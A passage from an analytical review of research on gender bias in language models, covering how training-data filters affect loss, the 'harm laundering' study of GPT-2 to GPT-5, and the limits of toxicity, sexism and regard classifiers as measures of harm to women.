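where $Z$ is the share of all the model's texts that the filter accepts. Because $Z$ is at most 1 and $c(x)$ is at least $\varepsilon$, it follows that $p'(x) \ge \varepsilon\,p(x)$. The loss per word-piece on a text of $n$ word-pieces is the negative logarithm of its probability, divided by $n$. Therefore

$$-\frac{\ln p'(x)}{n} \le -\frac{\ln p(x)}{n} - \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}.$$

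The filter can raise the loss by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of texts about women that it accepts and $n$ is the number of word-pieces in the text. If it accepts only one in a hundred, the loss on a text of 100 word-pieces can rise by at most 4.605/100, or 0.046. That is about 1.3% of the standard model's loss on sentences about actresses.

Suppose half of a model's texts are about women and half about men, and a filter accepts every text about men but only 1% of those about women. Of 1,000 texts, 500 about men and five about women remain, so women's share falls from 50% to 1%. The loss rises by 0.039 on texts about women and falls by 0.007 on texts about men. A researcher who looked only at loss would see a change far smaller than the 0.17 that Welbl's strictest filter added on harmless pages, even though readers would immediately notice that almost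 no texts were about women.

The increase in loss is small because the filter accepts or rejects a whole text, while loss is averaged over every word-piece. Filtering makes a text about a woman up to 100 times less likely, but if the text has 100 word-pieces, that reduction is spread over 100 predictions. For a text of 1,000 word-pieces, the increase is at most 0.0046. Even if the filter accepted only one text about women in a hundred million, the increase for a text of 100 word-pieces could not exceed 0.18.

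The proof covers blocking a model's texts, but Welbl and colleagues describe a case in which filtering the training data has the same effect. In this case, a model has learned its training data perfectly, so it produces texts in the same proportions as the data. If developers block some of those texts and train a new model on the rest, they are in effect training on filtered data. If the new model also learned perfectly, it would have the same bias as the blocking filter and the same small change in loss. Real models learn imperfectly and can exaggerate what is in their data, so the bound does not strictly apply to them.

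A large gap in loss can therefore be good evidence of bias, but a small gap is only weak evidence that a model is unbiased. Before filtering, for example, the standard model predicted existing sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but it could still have written about women much less often, or only in certain roles.

### Whether the text becomes more stereotyped

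The claim that filtering training data leads models to write stereotyped text rests mostly on citations. Stranisci and colleagues write that heavy flagging of women has been "linked to gender stereotyping" in generated text, and cite a 2019 study that introduced regard and a 2023 study that tested how models match pronouns to occupations. Both studies found stereotypes in models, but neither compared a model trained on filtered data with the same model trained on unfiltered data. Stranisci and Hardmeier leave the effects of filtering on trained models to future work, and Welbl and colleagues explicitly exclude stereotypes.

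These studies have shown that several filters remove text about women more often than text about men, and that one very strict filter made a model somewhat worse at predicting text about actresses. They have not shown that filtering makes a model describe women in more stereotyped ways. Worse prediction could also lead a model to write about women less often, more vaguely, or with more factual errors.

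Filtering could reduce stereotyping, because some of the text it removes is stereotyped. Suppose a collection has 1,000 sentences about women, of which 100 describe them as sexual objects, 200 show them doing housework and 700 are about other things. A word list removes 42 sentences, or 4.2%, the rate Stranisci and Hardmeier found for Western women. If 40 of these are sexual and two are about other things, the sexual share falls from 10% to 6.3%. If all 42 are instead about medicine or the law, the sexual share rises to 10.4%. In both cases, the share about housework rises from 20% to 20.9%. Because the removal rate is the same in both cases, it cannot show whether stereotyping rose or fell.

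Human judges face the same difficulty. When Stranisci and colleagues asked their two annotators for reasons, the annotators wanted to remove 41 sentences that they said treated sex workers as commodities. They wanted to keep 22 others, including an advertisement for call girls, because sex workers might otherwise disappear from the data. A filter that reduces stereotyping may well increase erasure, and vice versa.

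An example from Xu and colleagues shows how steering a model away from toxic language might produce a sexist result. They gave several versions of GPT-2 the beginning of a tweet whose author confronts a man for disrespecting a woman. One of the detoxified versions continued with "so I said that she shouldn't wear", which contains no rude word but seems to turn the conversation to the woman's clothes. This is a single sample from a very old model, and the model may simply have failed to follow the context.

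A proper experiment would train several models on the same web text and change only the filter. One model would learn from all the text, one from the filtered text, and one from a random selection the same size as the filtered text. A fourth could use a filter adjusted to make equally few mistakes about women and men. Researchers would then ask each model for thousands of stories and compare the traits and roles it gave to women, as Mickel and colleagues did with finished models. They would need to train each version more than once to rule out differences caused by chance in training. In 2021, each of Welbl's models took about five days to train on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips, so the experiment would not have been cheap, but a large laboratory could have afforded it.

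### Whether later training keeps the difference

Even if filtering changed the stereotypes a model learns in pre-training, later training might erase the change. *How far can bias go?* (2024) examined OLMo 7B after pre-training alone, comparing how often women appeared in different occupations in the model's text and in its training data, Dolma. The two were strongly correlated, and the model gave women an even smaller share than the data did in every occupation. This suggests that the mix of text in the training data matters. But if the model had simply copied the shares in its data, filtering with the sexual word list, which lowered women's share from 21.5% to 21.2%, would remove only about three women from every 1,000 characters.

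Gadhia and colleagues followed the newer OLMo 3 through its later training and found that female characters became more common, while the ranking of occupations largely persisted. Across all stages, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. If half of the artists were women, 89% of the secretaries and 0.6% of the carpenters would be women. The regression assumes that each stage of training multiplies the odds by the same factor in every occupation, so these ratios cannot by themselves show that the ranking persisted. The rates for individual occupations are better evidence, and they show that male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to be given to female characters.

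The two OLMo studies used different models and baselines, so their opposite findings about where the models started can both be true. The first model under-represented women compared with its training data, whereas OLMo 3, before its later training, over-represented them compared with US labour statistics in nearly all of 84 occupations. Neither study varied the filters, so the fact that an occupational stereotype survived later training is only indirect evidence that an effect of filtering would also survive.

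Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, argue that later training matters more. They studied BERT, a small language model from 2018, after training it further to do two jobs: guess people's occupations from online biographies and detect toxic comments. For biographies, they measured bias as the share of women in an occupation whom the program identified correctly, divided by the same share for men. They called this ratio $\text{TPB}_y$ for occupation $y$ and fitted

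$$\log \text{TPB}_{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{PRB}_y + \beta_2\,\pi_y,$$

where $\text{PRB}_y$ measures how strongly BERT associated the occupation with "she" rather than "he" before the further training, and $\pi_y$ is the share of women among the new biographies for that occupation. The new data had the larger effect. The same was true of the toxicity classifier.

Some of their other results fit the title less well. Equalising the numbers of women and men in each occupation did not reduce the bias, apparently because other words in the biographies still indicated gender. Deleting the 75 words most closely associated with "he" and "she" did reduce it. For toxic comments, the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned a given identity, much as a harsh filter would. This reduced the bias only in a version of BERT that had no earlier training. The ordinary version still classified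 the word "gay" on its own as toxic, presumably because of how people used it in BERT's original training text. Filtering a subject out of later training data can therefore leave a model's earlier associations in place.

Both tasks involved sorting text, so a chatbot that writes stories may behave differently. But the result for balanced biographies suggests that restoring women's share of the data may not be enough to repair a filter. If the remaining text still describes women narrowly, adding more of it will not make the descriptions more varied.

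Later training could also reverse the effect of a filter. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data containing increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. After pre-training, the models trained on more of this text were more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those same models became less toxic than the others. The researchers suggest that a model trained on many toxic examples represents toxicity more distinctly from other features of text, which makes it easier to suppress without affecting those other features.

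The experiment measured toxicity as Perspective defines it. If the explanation also holds for sexism, removing every sexist page from the training data might make it harder to later train away the sexism the model picks up elsewhere.

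## When toxicity scores fall and stereotyping remains

A model can score low for toxicity and still stereotype women. Toxicity classifiers score the wording of one text at a time, while a stereotype may be a politely worded claim or a pattern across thousands of texts.

In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested whether Perspective's scores could identify sexist tweets. They separated sexist phrasing, such as slurs, from sexist content, such as the questionnaire statement "Men are better leaders than women." On every collection of tweets, Perspective did worse than all the other methods, including a crude rule that flags any tweet with a gendered word like "mother". In a collection of kind-sounding sexism, the sexist tweets scored higher than the harmless ones but lower than the harmless tweets from a more hostile collection, so no single threshold could work for both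 collections.

Benevolent sexism is sexism that sounds kind. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises research which found that people who hold such views also tend to hold more hostile ones.

A pattern across many texts is even harder to detect with a toxicity score. Suppose a model writes 1,000 short biographies, half of nurses and half of surgeons, and each scores 0.01 for toxicity. The average score is 0.01 whether all the nurses are women and all the surgeons are men, or women make up half of each occupation.

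### The harm laundering study

In September 2026, Sarah Wyer, Sue Black and Noura Al Moubayed of Durham University published *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, which follows this problem through OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-5. They collected 450,000 completions, 30,000 from each of 15 models, using the sentence openings from Wyer and Black's GPT-3 experiment. A third of the prompts were about women, a third about men and a third about "people". GPT-5 counts as two of the 15 models because it was tested once with only the opening and once with an instruction to continue the sentence naturally.

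Software grouped the completions by topic, and several classifiers scored them for toxicity, regard, sexism and positive or negative tone. The researchers define harm laundering as what happens when a measure against harm appears to reduce one kind but transforms or redistributes it into forms that the measure's own tests cannot detect. They do not suggest that developers intend this. They look for three conditions:

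1. Explicit harm declines, so topics about sexual violence and physical threats become rarer.
2. Representation changes unequally. One group may gain positive topics that the other does not, or material that concerns a group may vanish from texts about it.
3. Standard toxicity classifiers give the changed text low scores.

Toxicity fell in the later models. The software found 15 topics with "rape" or "raped" among their main words, and 14 of them came from GPT-2 and the two earlier GPT-3 models. Prompts about women produced most of the texts in nearly all of these topics. The fifteenth came from a later GPT-3 model and contained only 51 texts, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 had none. Eight topics from later models included words such as "harassment", but in statements that nobody should suffer it. The researchers checked individual completions using quoted passages and software that recognises medical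 terms, which could have missed a few violent texts, but the decline is hard to doubt.

The gender gap in positive tone also reversed. The smallest GPT-2 model averaged 0.117 for positive tone in texts about men and 0.100 in texts about women. The earliest GPT-4 version in the study averaged 0.293 for men and 0.392 for women, and the average remained higher for women in every later version. Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed call this over-correction.

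Meanwhile, GPT-4's texts about women covered fewer topics.

| Generation | Topics, women | Topics, men | Women's topics as a share of men's | Texts in the five largest topics, women | Texts in the five largest topics, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 153 | 168 | 91% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3 | 290 | 274 | 106% | 16.1% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4 | 110 | 190 | 58% | 43.7% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5 | 219 | 245 | 89% | 44.2% | 32.5% |

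The abstract reports the drop from 91% to 58% as a 36% fall in women's topic diversity relative to men's, but omits the recovery to 89% at GPT-5. GPT-5's texts about women were still concentrated in a few large topics, and by that measure the gap with texts about men had grown. The topic software is partly random, and the researchers used a single random starting point. This makes the result repeatable but doesn't show how much it would vary with other starting points.

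### Breast cancer in texts about men

Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed found that GPT-5, when given only the opening, named breast cancer in 701 of 10,000 responses about men (7.0%) and in none of the 10,000 about women. One topic, containing 1,997 of the responses about men, had "breast" and "cancer" among its main words. They describe it as presenting breast cancer as a debate about men's rights and feminism. All three of their toxicity and regard classifiers gave these responses harmless scores, including 0.005 from Detoxify.

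That description of the topic seems too strong. Only 701 responses about men named the disease, so about 65% of the topic's 1,997 responses did not. The topic is also nearly the same size as the set of 2,000 responses to "Men can", and may consist mainly of them. The example the researchers quote lists questions the user might have in mind, including "Can men get HPV or breast cancer?", and reads like a chatbot's attempt to clarify the question.

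"Men can get breast cancer" may also be useful to write. An opening such as "Men can" calls for a fact worth stating, and this one corrects a common assumption and could prompt a man with a lump to see a doctor, whereas almost everyone already knows that women can get breast cancer. The study treats HPV as clinically affecting only women, but men contract it too, so a question about men and HPV is reasonable.

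This explains the 7.0% better than it explains the zero. "Women should" could easily lead to advice about breast screening, yet none of GPT-5's 2,000 attempts mentioned breast cancer. One could test the explanation by counting how often texts about women mention illnesses associated with men, such as heart attacks. If they appear often, GPT-5 is producing surprising facts for both sexes. The count for texts about "people" would also help, but the researchers do not report it.

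They call the absence erasure because the disease appears in the comparison group. The label fits Katzman and colleagues' definition better than Corvi and colleagues', as it does for the hypothetical health guide that leaves out menopause.

### Regard and toxicity over time

Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed also compared the size of the gap between women's and men's regard scores in each model with the model's release date. The rank correlation was +0.55 (p = .034). For gaps in toxicity, it was −0.23 (p = .42). They conclude that toxicity scores fall as representational harm grows.

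With only 15 models, the evidence for a trend is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the regard correlation runs from 0.01 to 0.81, and a direct test of whether the two trends differ gave p = .078. Several of the models are also closely related, such as the six versions of GPT-4, so they provide less information than 15 unrelated models would.

A larger problem is that the correlation uses only the size of the gap, not its direction. The next table gives the gaps in standard deviations, and a positive number means texts about women scored worse.

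| Generation | Gap in negative regard | Gap in toxicity (Detoxify) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +0.17 | −0.06 |
| GPT-3 | +0.06 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4 | −0.42 | +0.30 |
| GPT-5 | +0.33 | +0.54 |

GPT-4's large gap in regard favours women, but it counts towards the upward trend just as a gap against women would. GPT-5's gap is against women and about twice as large as GPT-2's. This is better evidence for the researchers' concern, although it comes from one model tested in two ways.

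The toxicity column does not fit the claim that toxicity scores registered no change. Measured in standard deviations, the toxicity gap moved against women in every generation and ended larger than the regard gap. The researchers attribute the GPT-5 figure to Detoxify misclassifying language about equality as abuse. If they are right, Detoxify scored harmless text as toxic, and the gap does not show harm any more than the low correlation showed safety.

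### What human readers found

The sexism detector and Detoxify often disagreed. The detector classed 22.0% of GPT-2's completions about women as sexist when Detoxify classed them as non-toxic. That share rose to 29.0% for GPT-3, then fell to 5.5% for GPT-4 and 0.4% for GPT-5 without the instruction. To find out which program was right, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed had people label 150 texts without showing them the model or the scores. These included 62 texts on which the programs disagreed and 23 from the breast-cancer topic. Three people labelled 50 of the texts, and all three agreed on 82% of them.

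The readers confirmed 77% of the disputed flags for GPT-2 and 69% for GPT-3 as demeaning or stereotyping, compared with none for GPT-4 and 8% for GPT-5. The samples were small. For example, the GPT-2 and GPT-5 percentages match 10 out of 13 texts and 1 out of 12. The readers judged none of the 23 breast-cancer texts demeaning, but the true rate could still be up to about 12%.

The researchers reply that they expected the breast-cancer result, because the harm lies in how the texts are distributed and each one is benign. This position is coherent and follows Rauh and colleagues' idea of distributional harm, but it greatly weakens the third condition. If each text is harmless, a classifier that scores one text at a time is right to give it a low score. A model that had really improved would also show less explicit harm and low toxicity scores, so it would meet the first and third conditions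 too.

The case for laundering therefore depends on the second condition, unequal change. The researchers list 1,853 topics, and some would differ between almost any two groups, so a difference alone is not enough to show harm. For example, they point out that later texts about men gained topics such as caregiving and emotional range, with no matching gain for women. But caring is a stereotype of women, and showing more men caring for others would weaken it.

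They also propose a way to tell laundering from improvement. If GPT-4 had improved, its texts about women should have become more positive, more respectful of women's credibility, more varied in topic and no less likely to mention other identities, such as religion or disability. Only tone improved at GPT-4. The credibility score, which the researchers themselves consider unreliable, barely changed between GPT-2 and GPT-4 (from 0.495 to 0.506, where higher means less credible), then dropped to 0.215 at GPT-5. Mentions of other identities fell from 30.8% to 1.1% in texts about women but only from 29.0% to 10.5% in texts about men. The software found those mentions with a list of hurtful words, so part of the fall may be due to fewer slurs. The narrower range of topics, which was clearest at GPT-4, is the most convincing of these signs of laundering.

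### Other causes and the neutral prompts

OpenAI changed much more than safety training between GPT-2 and GPT-5. It used different training data, built larger models, and taught later ones to answer requests in a helpful format. GPT-5's higher refusal rate for prompts about women also removed some texts before anyone could score them. Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed list all these possible explanations and say they claim a pattern across generations, not the effect of any one kind of training.

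One GPT-3 version, which OpenAI had trained on example answers but not yet on human ratings, replaced words with underscores in 53.9% of texts about women and 32.7% of texts about men. Some unequal treatment therefore existed before training on human ratings. The next version had that training, and its gap in regard between women and men was 77% smaller. This comparison covers only two models, but it counts against the idea that training on human ratings creates the problem. The researchers suggest that such training may create the problem only in larger models.

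Their main reply is that if cleaner training data had caused the changes, texts about "people" (the neutral condition) should have shifted in parallel, and they did not. The sexism detector and Detoxify disagreed on at most 0.2% of those texts in any generation, and sexual violence never formed a topic among them.

This shows that the models produce the material in response to the words "women" and "men", and not to the sentence openings alone. It does not rule out a change in the training data, because a rate that starts near zero has no room to fall, and removing misogynistic pages would mainly affect what a model writes about women. The neutral texts also complicate the account of GPT-4. In the three versions the researchers checked, regard for "people" resembled regard for women, which makes men the exception.

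Instructing GPT-5 to continue the sentence reduced several of the differences. Texts about women mentioned men more often than texts about men mentioned women, but the gap was 40.9 percentage points without the instruction and 8.8 with it. Users rarely type only two words, so the smaller figure is probably closer to ordinary use. The researchers make no claim about how often ordinary users encounter this material.

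### What the scores missed in the older models

Even if the argument about laundering fails, the study gives good evidence that a toxicity score is not a valid measure of harm to women. The best evidence comes from the oldest models. If the readers' sample is representative, about 17% of GPT-2's completions about women and 20% of GPT-3's were demeaning or stereotyping but scored below 0.1 on Detoxify, so a developer who checked only toxicity would have passed them.

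Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed argue that toxicity scores fail most where safety training is most advanced. For single texts, the readers' verdicts suggest the reverse, since they nearly always favored Detoxify when it disagreed with the sexism detector on text from later model generations. The scores were equally uninformative about patterns across texts for every generation of models.

Low scores also become harder to interpret as models improve. Welbl and colleagues had people read the output of their most strongly detoxified models, and the readers judged most of the texts with Perspective scores above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the most strictly filtered model's texts that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further would mostly have taught the model to avoid harmless text.

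### Sexism detectors, regard and other measures

A sexism detector measures the right thing, but its flags also become less reliable as models improve and sexist text becomes rarer. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* used a detector trained on EDOS, a dataset of sexist posts. *Attention at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023) reports the errors of another detector trained on the same data. That detector caught 624 of 970 sexist texts and wrongly flagged 121 of 3,030 non-sexist ones, so 84% of its flags were correct. Suppose it keeps those error rates but only 1% of 10,000 texts are sexist. It would catch about 64 of the 100 sexist texts and wrongly flag about 395 others, so only 14% of its flags would be correct. This may be one reason human readers confirmed so few of the disputed flags for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

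Another reason is that generated text differs from the posts on which such detectors train. Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed found that their detector flagged sentences such as "Women can achieve anything they set their minds to", and they excluded two models from some comparisons because of such errors. Samory and colleagues exposed a similar problem by asking people to make sexist tweets harmless with small edits. "Women are usually not as smart as men" could become a statement about height. One simple detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from about 90% to below 70% when the harmless examples were these edited tweets. Training on some of the edited tweets made detectors more robust.

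Sexism detectors also tend to miss the subtle cases that a toxicity score misses. *Sexism Identification in Tweets and Gabs using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that its models overlooked stereotypes and ideological sexism more often than explicit sexism. Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025) write in *Explaining Matters* that detecting sexism is still an open problem, partly because human annotators disagree about the finer categories.

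Regard comes closer to measuring how a text presents women, but the classifiers that score it have limited accuracy. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, trained the first one on 212 labelled sentences, and it was about 79% accurate on a test set of only 30 sentences. They had replaced every mention of a group with "XYZ" so that the labellers would not react to the group. A later version reached 84%, according to *ROBBIE* (2023), which still means that about one text in six gets the wrong label. If the errors are equally common for women and men, they largely cancel out in a comparison, but if they are not, they can create a gap by themselves.

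Different measures can also reverse a finding. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022) scored the same GPT-3 completions with two toxicity classifiers. Detoxify rated the texts about women 1.83 times as toxic as those about men, while Perspective rated them 0.85 times as toxic. The regard scores were almost equal (a ratio of 1.03). With another set of prompts, both toxicity classifiers rated the texts about women as more toxic. A study that uses only one of these classifiers and one set of prompts may therefore report a bias that a different classifier or set of prompts would reverse.

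Of these methods, only comparing topics can reveal that something is missing, such as the breast-cancer responses. It cannot show whether a topic is hostile, and someone still has to decide what a group of texts is about. The description of the breast-cancer topic is an example of how easily a label can imply more than the texts support.

People can judge meaning and context better than any of these programs, but they make errors. When Samory and colleagues had crowdworkers label 764 statements from psychological questionnaires, the majority agreed with the questionnaires on all but 21, most of which expressed benevolent sexism or sexism against men. People who read one text at a time also cannot see a pattern across thousands. A better test would be to give readers 50 texts about women and 50 about men, with names and pronouns hidden, and ask them which set is which and how the two differ.

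### Models from other companies

No other group appears to have published a reply to *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* or repeated the study on another company's models. Several other studies, however, have found low toxicity or little open sexism alongside stereotypes elsewhere.

*Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in German, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1. Perspective gave very low toxicity scores to the texts from all eight. When the researchers asked for a person with a stereotypical job, trait or hobby, such as someone who works on a building site, 58% to 68% of the people whose gender could be identified matched the stereotype, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The lowest figure came from a model without the usual safety training, but that model differed from the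 others in too many ways to show that safety training makes stereotypes worse.

The same models rarely agreed with openly sexist statements. Seven of the eight gave more sexist answers to statements about men than to those about women. Gnadt and colleagues take this as a sign that developers have concentrated on sexism against women. The study tested the models at only one point in time, so it cannot show that one kind of harm turned into another.

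Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Redirected, Not Removed* that safety training suppresses stereotypes in obvious tests but leaves them in subtle ones. They gave about 45,000 prompts to seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi-K2, and measured how often the answers followed a stereotype. For gender, 65% did, where 50% would mean no preference.

Kumar and colleagues' numbers do not fit this well. Across all the kinds of bias they studied, models that answered an obvious question about which of two people should get a position chose the stereotypical answer 98% of the time. When the models completed sentences, a subtler test, the figure was 82%. The results still show that a model's apparent bias depends heavily on the task. The models also refused to link a gender with a negative description slightly more often (3.7%) than with a positive one (0.3%), which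 suggests that training does less to prevent flattering stereotypes. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security vendor, so they have a commercial interest in finding such faults.

The stereotypes that remain may be easier to reduce than "laundering" implies. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models showed much less implicit bias when they reasoned before answering. For Gemini and Llama models, the change was small and not statistically significant. The results also combine 15 stereotypes, many unrelated to gender.

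Pikuliak (2025) found in *GenderBench* that models from different companies behave similarly on tests of gender bias, so some findings about OpenAI's models may well apply to others. He also suspects that researchers publish evidence of bias more readily than evidence of its absence, which would make the field look more certain than it should.

Gadhia and colleagues' work on OLMo 3 is the closest independent test of unequal change. Later training made stories about men more varied but hardly did so for stories about women. This resembles the narrower range of topics in GPT-4's texts about women. A change in pre-training data cannot explain the OLMo 3 result, because that data stayed the same throughout. But later training left women relatively better off as measured by regard.
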